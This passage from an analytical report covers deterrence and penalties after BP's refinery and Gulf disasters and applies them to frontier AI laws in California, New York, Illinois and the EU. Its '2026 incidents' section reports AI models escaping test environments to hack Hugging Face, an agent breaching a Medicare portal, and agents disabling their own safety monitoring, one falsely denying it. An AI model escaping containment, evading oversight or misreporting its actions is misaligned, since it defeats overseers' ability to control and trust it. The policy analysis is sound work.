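In October 2010 the agency that had replaced MMS made safety management programmes compulsory, 19 years after MMS first proposed them. The Safety and Environmental Management Systems rule requires each operator to have a programme that covers hazard analysis, training, the soundness of critical equipment, changes to plans and regular audits. The rule turned API's voluntary standard into law. In 2013 the government added requirements on workers' authority to stop unsafe work and on independent auditors.

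Britain, Australia and some other countries go further and require a "safety case". Before work begins, the company must identify what could cause a major accident and show the regulator how it will control each danger. It must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The regulator can reject the case, and after accepting it can hold the company to what it promised. Britain adopted this approach after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

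The National Commission described the American rule as a form of the same idea, although it also recommended something closer to the British approach for deep water. The Chemical Safety Board thought the two were very different. As of 2016, the American rule required a company to carry out a hazard analysis but not to reduce the risk to any particular level. The rule applied to operators and not directly to drilling contractors, so BP would have had to manage Transocean through its contract, which it had failed to do at Macondo.

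The regulator also did not approve a company's programme in advance. Its director, James Watson, said in 2012 that this was "by design", because he did not want companies to rely on the government to manage safety. A company can treat official approval as the end of its responsibility, but in a safety case system it remains responsible after the regulator accepts its case. The American regulator learned about the programmes mainly from outside auditors, and in 2016 the industry sponsored the only body that accredited them. After the first round of audits, the regulator complained that some reports were just completed checklists.

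A safety case would have made BP's treatment of Macondo harder to defend, because a risk register that ignored blowouts would not easily have satisfied a competent regulator. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also recommended that independent experts check critical equipment before drilling starts. The board still listed that recommendation as open in December 2016 on its page *Macondo Blowout and Explosion*. Such a check would probably have found the faulty wiring, which could not have passed the manufacturer's acceptance tests.

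But requiring companies to show in advance that their operations are safe does not guarantee safety. BP let pipes corrode on Forties Alpha, in British waters, more than a decade after the Piper Alpha disaster. In 2012 and 2013, North Sea regulators audited 11 rigs in five countries and found that the documents linking operators' and contractors' safety systems often did not make clear who was responsible for what.

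## Whether the penalties were large enough to deter

Most of BP's penalties before the blowout fell on companies that did no drilling in the Gulf. Even a penalty on the company doing the drilling won't deter violations if it is so small that breaking the law is still cheaper than obeying it.

### The deterrence condition

Economists usually judge the size of a penalty by a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's work of 1968. A company that cares only about profit will comply if:

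chance of being penalised × penalty > saving from violating

Complying with a safety rule is cheaper than violating it when the chance of having to pay the penalty is greater than the saving divided by the penalty. The saving is the money the company keeps by violating, such as the price of equipment it doesn't buy. The penalty is everything it would have to pay if the authorities acted. The chance of paying depends on whether anyone finds the violation and can prove it. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), a theoretical paper, uses the ratio of saving to penalty to work out how often a regulator must check.

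Prosecutors estimated that BP saved about $25 million at Texas City. A $50 million fine would deter that only if the chance of paying it were above 50%. The default maximum fine of $500,000 was 2% of the saving, so it could not have deterred BP even if BP had been certain to pay it.

The 50% threshold applies to any company and any amount of gain, because the Alternative Fines Act caps a fine based on gain at twice the gain. Such a fine can deter a violation only if the authorities punish it more than half the time. Prosecutors acted against BP after an explosion, so its chance of a criminal fine was at most about the chance of a serious accident.

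The longer a fine is delayed, the more likely it must be in order to deter. BP considered replacing the old equipment in 2002 and paid its fine in 2009. If it could earn 7% a year on the $25 million it had not spent, it would have had about $40 million by 2009, and the fine would have deterred it only if the chance of being fined was above 80%.

BP also paid more than $1.6 billion to settle civil claims. Adding that to the fine greatly lowers the threshold, to about a 1.5% chance of an explosion during the just over six years that the criminal charge covered. That is roughly one such explosion in 400 years of running the unit. A company interested only in money should have replaced the stack and moved the contractors if it thought the risk was any higher.

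This assumes that the spending would have removed the danger. If it had only halved the chance of an explosion, the threshold would double, to about one explosion in 200 years. An ageing unit whose blowdown stack had been in poor condition since at least 2003 could easily have exceeded even that level of risk.

The table applies the same calculation to BP's other cases. For the propane fraud, it uses the victims' loss of $53 million instead of BP's gain.

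| Case | Saving or gain | Penalty | Deters if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, default fine | $25 million | $0.5 million | Never |
| Texas City, agreed fine | $25 million | $50 million | 50% |
| Texas City, agreed fine and civil settlements | $25 million | $1.65 billion | 1.5% |
| Prudhoe Bay, 2007 plea | $9 million | $20 million | 45% |
| Prudhoe Bay, 2007 plea and 2011 federal settlement | $9 million | $45 million | 20% |
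| Propane fraud | About $53 million | $303 million | 17% |

Government penalties gave BP a stronger financial reason to avoid the fraud than to avoid either accident. At Texas City, nearly all the deterrence came from the victims' lawsuits.

### Why the threat of lawsuits did not prevent the explosion

If a 1.5% chance was enough to make safety the cheaper choice, BP's managers either misjudged the risk or did not expect to bear the cost themselves, and there is evidence for both.

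Rosenthal recorded BP's admission that it had not treated an overfilled tower as a credible threat and had chosen not to study the consequences. A bigger penalty has little effect on managers who think the chance of an accident is close to zero. Doubling the $1.6 billion would only have lowered the threshold from about 1.5% to 0.8%. BP's managers also had little reason to expect to pay that much, since BP's largest recent U.S. penalty for physically endangering workers was about $1.27 million.

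BP's engineers underestimated the cost of losing control of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, putting it at no more than $3 million.

The $1.6 billion also came out of the company's money, while the people who decided on maintenance had to meet budgets. BP's head office in London had ordered cuts of 25%. For a manager who expected to stay at the refinery for two years, the saving would improve results straight away, while most of the six years of risk would fall on later managers. A penalty on the company affects such a manager only if the company passes it on through pay or promotion, and BP hardly did this for process safety.

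It is hard to say which explanation matters more. They probably worked together, because a manager under pressure to save money has a reason not to commission a study that might show more spending is needed. But they require different remedies. Larger fines might lead a company to change how it pays its managers, but would have much less effect on a manager who has never been told about the danger.

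Deterrence also depends on the regulator's behaviour, which largely determines the chance of being penalised. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* presents a model in which raising the penalty does not reduce violations if the regulator is short-sighted and cannot commit to keep checking. The model is simplified, but OSHA's behaviour at Texas City looks similar, since it imposed a record fine in 2005 and did not check thoroughly until 2009.

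### The penalties beside BP's profits

The main penalties that BP had paid or accepted by 20 April 2010 total about $440 million over ten years. Of this, $303 million was for the propane case and about $137 million was for safety and environmental penalties. The $137 million includes a $12 million civil penalty from a 2009 settlement over pollution at Texas City, which Rosenthal noted was unrelated to the cause of the explosion. It excludes the disputed OSHA penalties, the fines at the Ohio refinery and many small sanctions.

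BP's accounts show a profit of about $16.6 billion for 2009. At that rate, the company earned $137 million in three days and the whole $440 million in ten. The $50 million criminal fine was about a day's profit for the group, but about three weeks' profit for the refinery, based on the victims' figure of $1 billion in the 14 months before the explosion.

These comparisons don't show that the penalties were too small, because profit is not part of the deterrence condition. A company that earns $16 billion and one that earns $100 million have the same financial reason to avoid a $50 million fine, as long as both can pay it. Whether a fine of a given size deters a company depends on how much the company saves by breaking the rules and how likely it is to be caught.

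Profit may also matter less directly, because senior managers have limited attention and those who set the budgets may never hear of a fine worth a day's profit. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an empirical study of public companies in the US, found that repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. It concluded that fines alone were unlikely to deter as well as they should. The pattern also has a more innocent explanation. A large company has more sites and staff, so it has more chances to offend, and if fines are based on the harm done, they will be a smaller share of a larger company's revenue.

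### Whether penalties reduce injuries

The deterrence condition describes how a profit-seeking company should respond to penalties. Researchers have also measured companies' actual responses, mostly by counting injuries after OSHA inspections.

*Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (Gray and Scholz, 1993) followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Injuries at a plant fell by 22% over the few years after an inspection that imposed a penalty. An earlier version, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, found no apparent effect from inspections without a penalty. It also estimated that OSHA's enforcement as a whole had cut injuries in the sample by only about 2%, because most plants received no penalty.

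The penalties were usually small compared with the cost of fixing the hazards, so the deterrence condition does not explain the result well. Gray and Scholz suggested that a penalty works by drawing managers' attention to safety. They had found other signs of this in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (Gray and Scholz, 1989). In their data, doubling the chance of a penalty and doubling its size had different effects on accidents, whereas under the deterrence condition the effects would be the same.

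The effect later faded. Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, repeated the analysis with newer data and a simpler method. An inspection with a penalty cut injuries by about 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98, and the last figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Correcting for how OSHA chose which plants to inspect raised all three estimates, the last to about 7%, but the decline remained, and they could not explain it. They also found smaller effects at the largest workplaces, which suggests that penalties would have less effect on a refinery with more than a thousand staff.

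All of this work is weakened by OSHA's tendency to inspect dangerous workplaces, because injuries at a plant that has just had an unusually bad year will often fall anyway. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided much of this problem by studying California firms that regulators had picked at random for inspection. Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, compared with similar firms that had no inspection. The plausible range for the fall in injury rates was wide, from about 2% to 18%.

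The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the full list from which regulators had drawn the inspected firms, so they matched those 409 firms with 409 others.

The same team later did a true randomised study, using a lottery that OSHA had run to choose among 13,251 high-injury workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* found that being put on the inspection list cut serious injuries by 3% over four years, and an actual inspection cut them by 4%. The result fell just short of statistical significance. This is the best-designed of these studies and it found one of the smallest effects, so the older figure of 22% probably overstates OSHA's effect in BP's time.

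A research review described in ISHN's *OSHA citations, penalties reduce workplace injuries* found strong evidence that penalties reduce injuries at the workplaces that receive them, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of a penalty does. A fine at Texas City could therefore improve safety there while doing little for safety at a refinery in Ohio, let alone on a drilling rig.

These studies all measure frequent harms, because disasters are too rare for samples of this size to show an effect. Gray and Scholz's sample amounts to about 48,000 years of plant operation. If one plant in 10,000 has a disaster each year, the whole sample would contain about five disasters, and a 22% reduction would mean one fewer, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. A fall in injuries also doesn't show that explosions have become less likely, as BP's refineries had demonstrated.

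### Whether escalation helps

The best evidence for graduated sanctions comes from air pollution enforcement. The EPA and the states label serious or repeat violators of the Clean Air Act "high priority violators", inspect them more often and fine them more heavily. A plant loses the label once it has fixed its problems.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how this worked at a large, unnamed Texas refinery. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up and a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals, so the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had a minor release the next year, the fine was double what it had paid for similar releases before. The fines and inspections continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it stopped being a high priority violator in 2013.

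The study examined whether escalation was worthwhile, using records covering more than 2.3 million quarters of plant operation from 2007 to 2013. It modeled each plant's choice between investing in cleaner equipment and accepting inspections and fines. It estimated that being a high priority violator was as burdensome to a plant as an extra fine of about $10,900 every quarter, on top of its actual fines. A typical investment was as burdensome as a fine of $480,000.

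Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) also used their model to simulate a system in which all violators faced the same fines, whatever their record. They estimated that this would increase the damage from pollution by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping pollution at its existing level would require fines 519% higher. Escalating fines work in the model because most plants invest to avoid the heaviest fines and so never pay them.

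This result strongly supports escalation, though it comes from a simulation and no regulator has tried the alternative. According to the working paper, making fines escalate even faster would achieve little more. Like the injury studies, the paper covers frequent harms. A leak caused by a closed valve is closer to process safety than a fall or a cut, but the model does not include rare catastrophes.

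It also describes a system that BP as a whole never faced. In the study, authorities enforced a single law, under which a plant's second violation at the same site reliably cost more than its first, whereas many authorities penalized BP under many laws.

Other research suggests that a mixture of measures works better than punishment alone. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, pooled 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on companies. Regulatory policies such as regular inspections did, but not consistently. Only combinations of measures consistently reduced offending. The studies covered many kinds of offence, and the pooled result does not measure the effect on disasters specifically.

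BP's case is a poor test of the finding, although it looks like a counterexample. BP faced a combination of fines, an audit, a prosecution and probation at Texas City, but its drilling business faced almost none of this before the blowout.

### Companies that keep offending

BP may be a less exceptional offender than its long record suggests. *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 study of 50 of the largest US companies, which found an average of 12 violations a year and that all 50 reoffended within five years. If nearly all very large companies are repeat offenders by this measure, a list of past penalties does little to identify the dangerous ones. The measure counts anything that led to a recorded penalty, from a paperwork failure to a fatal explosion, and some agencies record far more penalties than others.

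*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, some never did, and others offended repeatedly. The paper argues that a company with violations of a single kind may lack expertise in that area, while violations of many kinds point to its culture or structure. BP's violations ranged from a late report to a market fraud, which by this reasoning points to culture or structure. But most of the 33 studies covered only one or two types of offence, so they offer little evidence on whether the reasoning holds.

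Whether a company offended before or after it was punished also matters. Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Recidivism* (2026) argues that many supposed repeat offenders in price-fixing cases had run several schemes at once that were discovered one after another. Morrison Foerster is a law firm, and its argument helps companies accused of reoffending, but it applies to part of BP's record. The Prudhoe Bay pipeline leaked less than six months after BP settled with OSHA over Texas City, but BP had not inspected the inside of that line since 1998. The leak is poor evidence that BP ignored the Texas City penalty, because most of the neglect came before it.

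By contrast, BP planned and drilled the Macondo well after the penalties of 2005 and 2007, and had years to learn from them.

These studies count violations, which are mostly common events. They can help identify companies that need watching, but none estimates how much a record of violations raises the chance of a disaster.

### What the blowout cost BP

The penalties became far larger after the blowout. In November 2012 BP's Gulf subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to 14 charges and pay $4 billion, more than three times the previous record for a US criminal case. The *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013), by the United States and BP, lists $1.256 billion of this as fines. Another $2.394 billion went to restoring the Gulf coast's environment, and $350 million to research and training on oil spills.

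| Charge | Agreed fine | Maximum without the Alternative Fines Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter, 11 counts | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Negligent discharge of oil | $1.15 billion | $2.175 million |
| Killing migratory birds | $100 million | $15,000 |
| Obstructing Congress | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $1.256 billion | About $8.2 million |

BP faced the obstruction charge because it had told a House subcommittee that its best estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day and had withheld higher estimates.

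As at Texas City, the size of the fine depended on BP agreeing to it. Fines after a trial might have been less than 1% of the agreed sum. The table also shows how small the fine was for the deaths of the 11 men. The fine for the birds was 18 times as large, because prosecutors used the Alternative Fines Act for the environmental charges but not for manslaughter.

This time the government told the court that the penalties reflected the criminal history of BP's other companies, and it listed the Endicott, Texas City and Prudhoe Bay convictions as well as the propane case. Graduated sanctions require counting the whole group's record in this way, but here that happened after the disaster that such sanctions might have helped to prevent.

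The civil case produced larger sums. In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and bore 67% of the blame, with 30% for Transocean and 3% for Halliburton. The finding of gross negligence made BP subject to the Clean Water Act's higher limit of $4,300 a barrel. Barbier put the oil that entered the Gulf at 3.19 million barrels, according to *A Canary in a Coal Mine* (André, 2020). For that amount of oil, the higher limit raised BP's maximum penalty from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion.

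BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states in 2015 for about $20.8 billion. That included a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion, or about $1,700 per barrel spilled, which was two-fifths of the maximum. Most of the rest was for damage to natural resources and the economic losses of state and local governments.

The offshore regulator's penalties were much smaller than these. In 2011 it sought up to $45.7 million in total from BP, Transocean and Halliburton. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Too Big to Rein in, BP Continues Galloping Along, Unbridled and Unrepentant* compared this with BP's profit of $5.6 billion in a single quarter of that year. Even if BP had paid the whole amount, its profits at that rate would have covered it in about 18 hours.

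By early 2013 BP expected the disaster to cost it about $42 billion, including the criminal penalties, and the 2015 settlement was still to come. Its market value had fallen from $178.7 billion just before the blowout to $132.6 billion at the end of 2012. If another such disaster would cost $42 billion, a $1 million safeguard pays for itself by lowering the chance of one by one in 42,000. Since 2010 BP has therefore had ample financial reason to prevent another blowout, provided that its managers can recognise the danger.

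### BP's safety record since 2010

BP told the court in 2013 that it had learned from the disaster. In early 2011 it had set up a safety organisation whose staff worked alongside each business but did not report to its managers, and could stop work they thought unsafe. It had also ended or declined to renew contracts with 28 contractors and accepted all 26 recommendations of its own investigation. The guilty plea added requirements that closely matched the causes of the blowout. Outside experts had to verify the testing and maintenance of BP's blowout preventers, specialists had to approve its cement designs, and audits of its safety programme had to cover hired rigs as well as its own.

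These reforms went further than anything BP had done for drilling after Texas City. But the account of them comes from BP, which was asking a judge to accept its plea, and it lists the reforms without showing whether accidents became less likely.

Some early evidence was bad. In November 2010 the British safety regulator accused BP of failing to assess risks properly on its North Sea installations, in a notice quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform. BP knew by 21 September that the wall of a pipe on one installation, Schiehallion, had become severely thin, but it kept the pipe running and sent people to work near it. Three days later the pipe burst and released about 27 tonnes of fluid at 123°C. Another installation had 76 people on board and lifeboat places for 56. All this happened within months of the blowout, too soon for most of the reforms to have had much effect.

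The fatal fire at the Ohio refinery in September 2022 is harder to excuse, because it came more than 12 years after the blowout and 17 years after Texas City. Like the Texas City explosion, it began with an overflowing tower. BP had paid billions by then, but it had failed to act on a similar overflow in 2019.

OSHA's final fine of $135,000 fails the deterrence condition whenever BP's saving is larger than that, even if BP is certain to pay. As in 2005, any serious financial deterrent had to come from other sources, mainly civil claims.

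One fatal fire and the absence of a second Macondo are not enough to establish whether the penalties worked. André cites a study's forecast of another spill of that size within 12 to 16 years. If such spills are that rare, BP could easily have gone from 2010 to the present without one even if it had changed nothing.

Smaller accidents are common enough to show a trend, but a trend at BP would be hard to interpret because too much changed at once. In the years after the blowout, BP faced criminal penalties, civil claims, two court-ordered monitors, a suspension from federal contracts and new offshore rules, and it appointed a new chief executive. Any of these could have made it safer. BP also planned to sell about $38 billion in assets between 2010 and 2013, partly to pay for the spill. It sold the Texas City refinery in 2013 and its Alaskan business in 2020. A company that owns fewer old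 refineries and pipelines will have fewer accidents at them, even if it runs the remaining ones no better.

We also can't observe how BP would have behaved without the penalties. Its competitors are an imperfect comparison, because they saw the same disaster and came under the same new rules. If their safety records improved as much as BP's, the penalties might have deterred the whole industry, or the new rules might have caused the improvement and the penalties made no difference. Comparing many operators on warning signs such as kicks and leaks, adjusted for how much drilling and refining each company did, could help distinguish between these explanations. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the fines from the effects of everything else that happened to BP after April 2010.

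## What the BP case implies for penalties on AI developers

BP paid its largest penalties after the Gulf disaster. Frontier AI developers have not caused an accident on that scale, so the penalties that matter for them now are the smaller ones meant to come before such an accident. Legislators have written most of these smaller penalties since 2025.

### The penalties in December 2026

In the United States these penalties come from individual states. California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its penalties apply only to developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

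- publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
- report "critical safety incidents" to that office within 15 days
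- make no materially false statements about these risks

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*) and brought most of the text close to that of California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*,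 so no one can violate it yet.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same two maximums, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duties on audits and safety frameworks start a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

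The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Ignoring a request for information or refusing to let the Commission test a model is enough for a fine. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

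| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties available from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 | 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | Same |
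| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | Commission can test the model |

The state laws may not last. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the consulting firm KPMG warned that the laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it. Until such a law passes, Davis Wright Tremaine argues, the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

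### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in environments meant to keep them off the internet. The models exploited weaknesses in those environments to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. Faisal (2026) gives this account in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relied on Euronews.

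California decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
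- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A model that escapes and breaks into another company without injuring anyone does not easily fit any of these. Offshore drilling had the same gap, because MMS did not require companies to report most near misses. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the first. Wiener is defending his own bill, but he is right that the narrower law failed to cover an obvious warning sign.

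The EU has gone further. OpenAI filed a serious incident report there that it may not have been required to file, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The Commission's AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and demanded more. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, which is why Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the episode as a test of the Act's limits. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal cases could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Faisal reported that the decision might slip to January.

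By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the breach "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In two further cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

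None of these disclosures proves that OpenAI broke a law. The false denial comes closest to SB 53's fourth kind of incident, but it would count only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, the law would have required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. By 6 December no authority had publicly announced a fine for any of the incidents.

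In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). BP, by contrast, opened no formal investigation after the kick at Macondo in March 2010. But no US law required OpenAI to pause, or to satisfy anyone else before resuming.

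### Whether violations add up

BP Products could tell a court that it had no criminal history, because an affiliate had committed the earlier felony. An AI developer could make the same argument under SB 53, which counts affiliates' combined revenue in determining whether the penalties apply but has no rule for combining their violations. The maximum penalty also doesn't increase for repeat violations.

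New York and Illinois increase penalties for repeat violations, but only once. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* triples the maximum penalty after the first violation and does not raise it again. It does not mention violations in other states or by affiliates, so it most naturally reads as counting only a developer's own violations of the New York law. On that reading, a company that had paid penalties in California would still be treated as a first offender in New York.

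This matters less for AI than it did for BP, whose businesses had different regulators. A frontier developer typically publishes one framework for all its models, and the state laws are similar, so a single failure to follow the framework could break the law in California, New York and Illinois, and all three attorneys general could sue over it. That would increase the total penalty, but it would not be escalation, because none of them would be responding to the developer's record.

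The EU comes closer to having one record because a single authority oversees general-purpose models for all member states. The maximum fine is based on worldwide turnover, so a developer with little business in Europe doesn't get a lower maximum.

### What one regulator can learn from another

MMS had no routine duty to ask what OSHA had found at BP's refineries. The new state laws allow regulators to share incident reports but do not require them to.

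Under SB 53, California can pass a report to its legislature and governor, "appropriate state agencies" and the federal government. The law does not list other countries. Before sharing a report, California must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's office has broader power and can send reports to other governmental entities at its discretion. Both states must publish yearly summaries, but these will be anonymous, so a regulator elsewhere could not use them to identify a developer with repeated problems.

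The gap has already had consequences. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). Australia waited about three months to learn of an incident involving its Medicare portal.

Workers can also alert regulators to dangers. BP staff and contractors' employees knew about corrosion and about skipped inspections long before the regulators did. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general about a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Stuart Sneed, the technician who lost his job after finding a crack in a BP pipeline, worked for a contractor. Someone in his position at an AI developer would probably have to rely on older, more general laws.

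### A worked example

Under the deterrence condition, a penalty works only if the company expects to pay more than it saves. Suppose a developer's published framework promises an outside safety test before each release, but the developer skips the test to release a model sooner and saves $20 million. That figure is invented for the arithmetic. The EU row also assumes that the developer's worldwide turnover is $10 billion a year.

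| Penalty | Maximum | Deters if the chance of paying is above |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Never |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | Never |
| California, New York and Illinois, with repeat violations in the last two | $7 million | Never |
| EU, 3% of an assumed $10 billion turnover | $300 million | 6.7% |

Even if all three states were certain to collect their maximum penalties, the developer would keep $13 million of its saving. California's $1 million maximum outweighs only savings below $1 million, or below $500,000 if the chance of paying is 50%.

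An attorney general could raise the total by counting more violations, as OSHA did at Texas City by penalising each uncorrected item separately. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If a court accepted 30 violations in the example, one for each hazard the developer had failed to test for, the maximum penalty would be $30 million. That would deter the developer if the chance of having to pay it were above 67%. But OSHA was multiplying a daily penalty for uncorrected hazards, and SB 53 has no such penalty.

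The developer could also skip the test legally by dropping outside testing from its framework. SB 53 mostly requires companies to keep their own promises, and it lets them change those promises if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Having to make the change publicly may deter a company that depends on customers' trust. BP had a similar option with its Texas City auditor's recommendations.

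The EU's maximum penalty is easily large enough here, but it depends on the company's size rather than on how much the company saved or how much harm it caused. The Commission can also impose less than the maximum, and it must first show intent or negligence.

Lawsuits could change these figures, as they did at Texas City. The RAISE Act creates no new right to sue but leaves existing rights in place, and Bot Mutiny's list of OpenAI incidents already includes a Hugging Face lawsuit. But such claims require a victim with a provable loss, so a developer pays no damages for skipping a test if no harm results.

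### Who checks that a fault is gone

For more than three years after the 2005 settlement, BP's auditor did not independently check whether BP had made the repairs. SB 53 requires no outside check, only that a developer describe how it uses third parties. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, with the delay meant to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped that requirement. However, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that Newsom signed bills relating to independent audits in September 2026.

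Illinois will require the audits, and developers will have to publish redacted versions of the reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. This improves on Texas City only if the auditors look at more than paperwork. They will assess whether a developer complies with the law, which largely means following its own framework, and a vague framework is easy to follow.

Sampling will be harder for AI agents than it was at a refinery, where an engineer could count the relief valves and pick one in ten. There is no list of the situations an agent might meet, so an auditor can't say what share of them a test has covered. OSHA's later rule that experts review every item in the most dangerous category is easier to apply to AI, because a developer can list its most dangerous known failures and an auditor can check the fix for each one.

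The state laws also have no equivalent of abatement. They let an attorney general sue for a past violation but set no deadlines for correcting a fault, and no penalty grows while the fault remains. New York's only daily penalty, $1,000, is for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement.

The EU can demand corrective measures and fine a provider that ignores them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). These powers are much closer to OSHA's. But the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The US pipeline regulator had more than twice as many inspectors when it missed BP's corroding lines, although its rules did not cover those lines at the time.

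### Stopping a model before it does harm

SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model. New York's law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer with a dangerous model could still file a complete and accurate one. A developer that refused to file would owe $365,000 a year.

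In the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model before its release, restrict access to it or have it withdrawn, without waiting for an accident. The test of intent or negligence applies to fines. On paper, the Commission has the power that the regulator lacked at Texas City until the 2010 agreement.

Taking a model off the European market is the EU's strongest power, but it would not necessarily have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since the models were being tested inside OpenAI. The most serious known incidents began in internal testing, and the EU can use this power in such cases only if the Act covers escapes during testing, which is disputed. California's law does cover internal use, but it only requires developers to manage the risk and submit summaries.

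A regulator may also leave a power unused, as MMS and EPA did with BP. SB 53 has a problem similar to EPA's difficulty over military fuel, since the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### Where AI differs from oil

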